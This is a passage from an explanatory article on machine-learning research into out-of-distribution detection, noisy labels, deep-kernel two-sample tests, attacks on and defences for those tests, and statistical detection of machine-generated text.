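| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the ID region has a known maximum size |

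For far-OOD data, Garov and Chaudhuri prove a result similar to the 2022 claim about nearest-neighbour detectors, but they require only the ID data to lie in a bounded region. They assume the algorithm knows the distance τ and an upper limit R on the diameter of the ID region, in d dimensions.

1. Draw N ID examples and place a ball of radius τ around each. Accept an input if it falls in at least one ball. Every OOD input is more than τ from every ID input, so the OOD risk is zero.
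2. To bound the ID risk, divide a region that contains all the ID data into M small cubes with diagonal τ. Fewer than (2√d R/τ)^d cubes are enough. If a cube contains a training example, the detector accepts the whole cube.
3. Ignore the cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the ID probability. Together they add at most ε to the risk.
4. All N examples miss any one of the other cubes with probability at most exp(−εN/M). The probability of missing at least one is therefore at most M exp(−εN/M), which is no more than δ if N = (M/ε) ln(M/δ).

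In two dimensions, with R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives at most 800 cubes and about 155,000 examples. The number of cubes grows exponentially with the dimension. For images in the MNIST format with pixel values from 0 to 1, R is about 28. If τ is 1, which is the distance between two images that differ only in one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, the bound on M is about 10^2505. The proof includes an explicit algorithm, but the algorithm's guarantee is no more useful for real images than the 2022 guarantees.

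If R is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it. It draws (2/ε) ln(2/δ) examples, or 148 for the values above, and measures the distance from the first example to the farthest. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, a ball of that radius around the first example contains all but ε/2 of the ID probability. The algorithm then runs the bounded version inside the ball. The total number of examples it uses depends on the radius it finds, so the guarantee is non-uniform.

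No algorithm can do this uniformly. Given one that uses at most N examples, take 3N points spaced 2τ apart and make 2N of them ID and the rest OOD. The algorithm receives at most N of the ID points and has no basis for classifying the others. For some arrangement of the points, its expected risk is at least the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2.

**Smooth densities.** These results address part of the near-OOD problem, because the ID and OOD data may come arbitrarily close as long as their supports do not meet. The assumption is Hölder continuity, which limits how fast a density f can change:

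|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ

The algorithm must know C and γ. If the OOD density is smooth, it is zero at every ID example and cannot rise far nearby, so the algorithm can accept small cells that contain ID examples while admitting few OOD inputs. If the ID density is smooth, it must fall towards zero near the OOD data. In that case, the algorithm counts the examples in each cell and accepts only those cells with many. Either assumption excludes the counterexample above, in which the OOD data lie at one point and the ID density drops abruptly to zero at the edges of a narrow gap.

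If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region that includes them all. A detector can therefore safely accept any input in the hull. On the number line, the hull is the interval from the smallest example to the largest, and detection is uniformly learnable. In two dimensions, this method can fail if nearly all the ID probability lies on the circumference of a circle and a little lies inside. The hull of any finite sample touches the circumference only at the sampled points, so the detector rejects almost all new ID inputs. If the ID distribution has a density, the boundary has zero probability, and the hull contains nearly all the ID probability once the sample is large enough. There is still no uniform guarantee, because a density can be concentrated arbitrarily close to the circumference.

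Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the gap between uniform and non-uniform learning may help explain why detectors work in practice. But they concede that their results "generally fall short of explaining this practical success". All their guarantees are for the worst domain in the space, and they propose studying average performance instead.

### Learning from positive examples

In positive-only learning, an older branch of learning theory, an algorithm sees only examples from inside an unknown set and must learn to recognise the whole set, with errors counted both inside and outside it. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, point out that OOD detection with one ID class can take this form. They characterise learnability for "proper" algorithms, which must return a classifier from the hypothesis space, as in the 2022 definition.

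Improper algorithms, which may return any rule, were already known to succeed if and only if the finite intersections of the accepted sets have finite VC dimension. They therefore fail in the example with one missing point. The original space has VC dimension 1, but intersecting its sets can remove any finite collection of points, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension.

An improper algorithm can reject every input that at least one classifier consistent with the examples rejects, which a proper algorithm may be unable to do. In the earlier example, one digit reader wrongly accepts letters and the other wrongly accepts ankle boots. An improper algorithm can reject both, but a proper one has to pick one of the two readers.

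Garov and Chaudhuri had stated that the choice of hypothesis space does not affect learnability, as long as the space contains a perfect classifier for every domain. They proved only that whatever is learnable with a restricted space is also learnable with all possible rules. The example shows that the converse fails.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that proper learning is possible if and only if the hypothesis space has finite VC dimension and a property called uniform exterior separability. This property requires that, for any tolerance η, there is a list length M(η) that works for every set of examples. For each set, there must be a list of M(η) classifiers, all consistent with the examples, in which at most a share η accept any given input that the examples do not force the algorithm to accept. An algorithm that picks a classifier from the list at random then accepts any one such input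 with probability at most η. Some hypothesis spaces can be learned by a randomised proper algorithm but not by a deterministic one.

Intervals on the number line satisfy this condition, because the smallest interval around the examples is in the hypothesis space. The 2022 theorem implies that the same intervals are unlearnable in the separate space, where OOD inputs may lie between ID inputs. Positive-only learning excludes that case by assuming that some interval perfectly separates ID from OOD inputs.

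### The wrong question and the use of unlabelled data

These theories concern whether a suitable detector exists. Yucen Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues instead criticize the detectors people use. In *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, they argue against relying on the uncertainty or internal features of a classifier trained only on ID classes. They see no simple fix, because such training doesn't teach the classifier to identify OOD inputs.

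The 2022 theorems do not answer this objection because they do not cover ordinary training. But in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment, digits usually scored higher than letters and noise, so an ordinary classifier can still help indicate whether an input is OOD.

One alternative is to allow OOD data in training. According to the 2024 journal paper, detectors trained with examples of OOD data perform much better, but the paper excludes them because such examples may not be available. Unlabelled data from deployment are easier to obtain and can provide information that ID data alone cannot. In the two-point example, b makes up 55% of all inputs when α is 0.1 and 95% when α is 0.9, so a large unlabelled sample would be enough to choose the right classifier.

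Xuefeng Du, Fang, Ilias Diakonikolas and Yixuan Li developed this idea in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, presented at ICLR 2024. Their method, SAL ("separate and learn"), starts with a mixed set of unlabelled inputs and a classifier trained on labelled ID data. For each unlabelled input, it computes the gradient of the loss, which describes how the classifier's weights would change if it trained on that input with its own predicted label. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID data and finds the direction in which the differences are largest overall. Inputs whose differences are large in this direction become candidate outliers. SAL then trains a second classifier to tell the labelled ID data from these candidates.

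To prove the guarantee, Du and colleagues first bound the errors of the filter, which can miss OOD inputs or pick out ID inputs by mistake, and then use these bounds to limit the error of the final detector. The filter needs the gradients of the unlabelled data to differ enough from those of the ID data. It also relies on a classifier trained only on the ID classes, so Yucen Li and Daohan Lu's objection applies to the filter, but not to the second classifier, which is trained to separate ID inputs from likely OOD ones.

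## Two-sample tests, adversarial robustness and noisy labels, 2018 to 2026

OOD detection classifies one input at a time, while a two-sample test checks whether two batches of data come from the same distribution. This can be possible even where detection is not. In the two-point example, where ID inputs are equally likely to be a or b and OOD inputs are always b, a single b could be ID or OOD. But ID data would produce a batch of 20 b's only about once in a million times, so such a batch is almost certainly not ID. However, the test does not identify which individual inputs are OOD.

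The Sydney researchers' deep-kernel tests date from 2020. Before that, Bo Han and Feng Liu worked on mislabelled data.

### Noisy labels

A large network can memorise its training data, including examples with wrong labels. It usually learns the correctly labelled examples first, so early in training a wrong label tends to produce a high loss. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) used this tendency to filter the data during training. Han was then at the UTS Centre for Artificial Intelligence, AAII's predecessor, and at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. His seven co-authors included two from the UTS centre and three from RIKEN.

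Co-teaching trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. From each small batch of training examples, each network selects the ones on which its loss is lowest, and the other network learns from them. A network that learned from its own selection would reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's. The networks keep every example at first, then discard a growing share over the first ten passes through the data, until that share equals the proportion of wrong labels. They therefore drop most mislabelled examples before memorising them.

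In the hardest test on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues mislabelled 45% of the training examples in each class as one particular other class. Co-teaching classified 72.6% of correctly labelled test images accurately, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training and 58.1% for the next-best method, which uses a single network to select low-loss examples. When only 20% of labels were wrong, at random, a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled did slightly better than Co-teaching.

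These experiments assumed a known noise rate, and accuracy depended heavily on the share of examples discarded. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels, discarding 45% of the examples gave an accuracy of 87.6%. Discarding 56.25% raised it to 97.9%, but discarding 67.5% lowered it to 69.5%.

*Butterfly* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on labelled data from one source must work on unlabelled data from another. A "domain" here is a single source of data, not a pairing of ID and OOD distributions. Feng Liu, Jie Lu and Guangquan Zhang were at the UTS centre, and Liu was also at RIKEN. Han had moved to Hong Kong Baptist University but kept his RIKEN affiliation.

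Butterfly uses four networks in two pairs. The first pair trains on the noisily labelled source data and on target data that it has labelled itself. It labels a target example only if both networks agree and at least one gives the label a probability above 0.9 or 0.95. The second pair trains only on these target examples and becomes the final classifier. Within each pair, the networks exchange low-loss examples, as in Co-teaching, so the method filters both the original labels and the ones it assigns.

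Liu and his co-authors tested Butterfly by transferring between MNIST and a set of synthetic digits. As they raised the share of wrong source labels from 5% to 70%, accuracy on the target data fell quickly for four existing adaptation methods, while Butterfly's remained stable. The paper also proves an error bound for the general problem, but the bound does not cover Butterfly's combination of four networks.

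Many domain adaptation methods reduce a measured distance between the source and target distributions, often maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Feng Liu's next project used MMD to build a stronger two-sample test.

### Learning a kernel for a two-sample test

MMD depends on a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Let X and X′ be independent draws from a distribution P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. Then

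MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms are average similarities within each distribution, and the last is the average similarity between them. Suppose the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. For the ID and OOD distributions in the two-point example, MMD² is 1/2 + 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/2. For two copies of the ID distribution, it is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = 0. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are the same.

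With n inputs from each distribution, the test estimates MMD² by averaging the following quantity over all pairs i ≠ j:

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

The usual choice is a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2s²), where the width s determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel is characteristic, but it treats every region and direction of the input space alike. If two distributions differ only in the shape of their clusters, a test using this kernel may need a very large sample to detect the difference.

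Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, had a neural network learn the measure of similarity instead. Feng Liu, Lu and Zhang were at AAII. Liu was also affiliated with the Gatsby Unit at University College London, where Wenkai Xu and Arthur Gretton worked, and Danica Sutherland was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Their kernel is

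k(x, y) = [(1 − c) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + c] q(x, y)

where φ is a neural network that turns an input into a list of features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, and c is a number between 0 and 1. The term with c keeps the kernel characteristic even if φ gives two different inputs the same features.

The test has four steps:

1. Split each sample into a training part and a test part.
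2. On the training parts, adjust φ, c and the two kernel widths to maximise an estimate of MMD²/σ, where σ measures the random variation in the estimate of MMD².
3. Compute MMD² between the two test parts with the finished kernel.
4. Pool the test parts, divide them at random into two new groups and compute MMD² again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of these values that are at least as large as the original, and the test rejects the hypothesis of equal distributions if the p-value is below 0.05.

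The shuffling works because the inputs are interchangeable if both samples come from one distribution. In that case, the original MMD² should look like any of the shuffled values. The data split is necessary because a kernel can pick up chance differences in the data used to train it. Without the split, a valid permutation test would have to retrain the kernel after every shuffle.

The objective in step 2 comes from a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. For large n,

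power ≈ Φ(√n MMD²/σ − r/(√n σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and r is the rejection threshold for n times the estimated MMD². As n grows, the first term in the brackets increases and the second shrinks, so the most powerful kernel is approximately the one with the highest MMD²/σ. Maximising MMD² alone would be a mistake. Multiplying a kernel by ten makes MMD² ten times as large but leaves the test unchanged, and the ratio correctly stays the same because σ also grows tenfold.

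Sutherland and others had proposed this objective in 2017. The 2020 paper added the first proof that a kernel chosen this way from a finite sample approaches the best available kernel as the sample grows. A popular alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and check whether its accuracy exceeds 50%. The paper also showed that this is equivalent to an MMD test with a crude kernel, which records only which side of the classifier's boundary an input falls on and ignores how far away it is.

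The paper also tests whether CIFAR-10 differs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that Recht and colleagues collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set. Classifiers are substantially less accurate on the new images. A systematic difference between the two sets could explain this, but Recht and colleagues had found no significant difference with a classifier-based test. Feng Liu and colleagues trained several tests on 1,000 images from each set and applied them to another 1,031 from each. The deep-kernel test rejected the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same in 74.4% of runs, compared with 58.8% for the best of the older tests and 31.6% for a Gaussian kernel with an optimised width. If the distributions were the same, the rate would be about 5%.

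This is good evidence that the images differ, although the runs are not independent because they all used the same 2,031 images from CIFAR-10.1. It does not establish that the difference causes the drop in accuracy. The advantage of a deep kernel also depends on the data. With 400 real MNIST digits and 400 computer-generated ones, the deep kernel test had a power of 99.6%, against 36.3% for the Gaussian kernel. On four-dimensional data from particle physics, with samples of 3,000, the deep kernel's power was 40.3% and the Gaussian kernel's was 37.6%.

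### Detecting adversarial data

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier err. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner reported that an MMD test failed to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) and got the same result, but they attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had used the test. Ruize Gao was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and at Hong Kong Baptist University, where Han also worked. Feng Liu was at AAII. The paper appeared at ICML in 2021.

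The earlier test applied a Gaussian kernel to raw pixels. Adversarial changes to pixels are small, at most 8 of 255 brightness levels in many of the experiments, but they strongly affect the features inside a classifier because they are designed to change its output. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the form of the deep kernel but took φ from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on natural images. Earlier researchers had also neglected to tune the kernel for test power. The new test, semantic-aware MMD, does this by choosing c and the two widths to maximise MMD²/σ.

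Another flaw was that the permutation test assumes the images are independent, but an attacker may produce several adversarial images from one photograph. This dependence can cause far too many false alarms, in which the test reports a difference between identical distributions, so a high detection rate would mean little. Gao and colleagues replaced the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the MMD estimate by correlated random numbers to simulate the values that dependent data would produce if the distributions were equal.

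Semantic-aware MMD had the highest detection rate of the tests compared for power, using batches of 500 images and six kinds of attack. The researchers excluded two other tests, built on features that others use to detect adversarial images, because the tests flagged natural batches much more than 5% of the time. Semantic-aware MMD also worked when its features came from a different network from the one under attack.

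Gao and colleagues then altered images to fool both the classifier and the test. The test still detected them, and only 61% fooled the classifier, compared with 100% of ordinary adversarial images. However, semantic-aware MMD trains its kernel on part of the batch being tested, so the attack could target only a version with fixed parameters. They recommend the test for checking whether a dataset contains adversarial images, which suits a method that works on whole batches.

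### Attacks on the tests themselves

An attacker who knows the test's trained kernel and only wants to deceive the test has an easier task. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that small changes to one batch can hide a real difference between two distributions. Xilie Xu was at the National University of Singapore, Jingfeng Zhang was at RIKEN, and their co-author Feng Liu had moved to Melbourne.

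The attack searches for changes that minimize the test's objective, such as MMD²/σ, within a limit on how much each input may change. On CIFAR-10 images, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels, it cut the power of the deep-kernel test from 100% to 19%. Running six different tests and rejecting if any one of them rejected gave a power of only 43%.

The proposed defence trains the kernel on attacked data. At each step it alters one of the training batches to lower MMD²/σ, then adjusts the kernel to raise the ratio on the altered batch. The table gives the power of the ordinary deep kernel and of this robust version.

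| Data | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, no attack | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| MNIST | 100% | 9% | 100% | 98% |
| Two-dimensional clusters | 100% | 13% | 100% | 19% |
| Particle physics | 100% | 3% | 53% | 23% |
| High-dimensional Gaussian mixtures | 100% | 26% | 61% | 0% |

The defence works well on images but is unreliable on other data. On the Gaussian mixtures, it made the test worse even under attack. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacks used in training were too strong for the kernel to learn from, and that robustness requires more training data.

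### Machine-generated text

A two-sample test can treat a document as a batch of sentences and compare it with a collection of human writing. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), who included Han, took this approach in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. They extracted features with a language model that OpenAI had trained to recognise GPT-2 output, and trained a deep kernel on these features.

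Training the kernel with the 2020 method gave unstable results when the machine-generated texts came from several language models with different styles. If X is a human text and Y a machine-generated one, MMD² includes the term E[k(Y, Y′)], so maximising MMD² favours a kernel that makes machine-generated texts similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues dropped this term from the training objective, leaving E[k(X, X′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)], again divided by σ.

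A two-sample test used to detect machine-generated text rejects any text that differs enough from the reference collection, including human writing in an unfamiliar style. Such an error could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating. *Deep Kernel Relative Test for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Song, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a relative test, which compares the text with both human and machine-generated samples. Yiliao Song was at the University of Adelaide, Zhenqiao Yuan and Feng Liu were at Melbourne, and Zhen Fang was at AAII.

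Let D be the squared MMD between the text and the human samples minus the squared MMD between the text and the machine-generated samples. A positive D means that the text is closer to the machine-generated samples. The test computes

p = Φ(−D / standard error of D)

and flags the text if p is below 0.05, which requires D to be more than about 1.64 standard errors above zero. If D is 0.02 and its standard error is 0.01, p is 0.02 and the test flags the text. If the standard error is 0.02, p is 0.16 and the text passes as human. A text that is equally far from both collections has a p of 0.5 and also passes, so an unusual style is no longer enough for an accusation.

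The kernel still comes from the two-sample objective. Song and colleagues justify this with experiments in which kernels that worked well in two-sample tests also worked well in relative ones. They compared their detector with twelve alternatives, including variants of their own method, usually on passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The data came from essays they had GPT-4o rewrite and from public benchmarks covering several language models, non-English text and attempts to evade detection. They report better detection than existing methods and far fewer false positives than a two-sample test.

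The relative test depends on its machine-generated samples. If a newer model's text is closer to the human samples than to the older machine-generated ones, it will pass as human. Overlap is also a problem here, because a person and a machine can write the same passage. Song and colleagues warn on their public demo that the tool is not foolproof and that its accuracy may vary with the length and quality of the text.

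Other groups have developed detectors with statistical guarantees, including *AdaDetectGPT* (2025), which uses both machine learning and statistics computed from a language model. Detectors can also test for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) points out that this requires details of how the model generates text, which developers often keep private. The relative test does not need these details, only sample texts.

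### Independence testing and language models in 2026

Liu now gives his main priorities as hypothesis tests that adapt to the data and evaluations of large language models with statistical guarantees, and does not list OOD detection among them.

In February 2026 the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted a paper by his team on independence testing, which checks whether two variables are related. A two-sample test can do this by comparing the observed pairs with pairs formed by shuffling one of the variables. If the variables are independent, both sets of pairs have the same distribution, so a difference is evidence of a relationship. The paper presents two related ways to learn powerful independence tests, with theoretical guarantees.

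A paper that ICLR accepted in January applies a measure of independence to machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Liu also plans to evaluate, with guarantees, how well language models resist "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around their safeguards) and how much private data they leak.

He is also studying e-processes, which let a tester check the evidence after every new observation and stop at any time without exceeding the chosen false-alarm rate. The 2020 permutation test's 5% rate applies only to a single test on a sample of fixed size. Repeating the test each time new data arrived would make a false alarm increasingly likely, which is a problem for anyone monitoring a model in continuous use.
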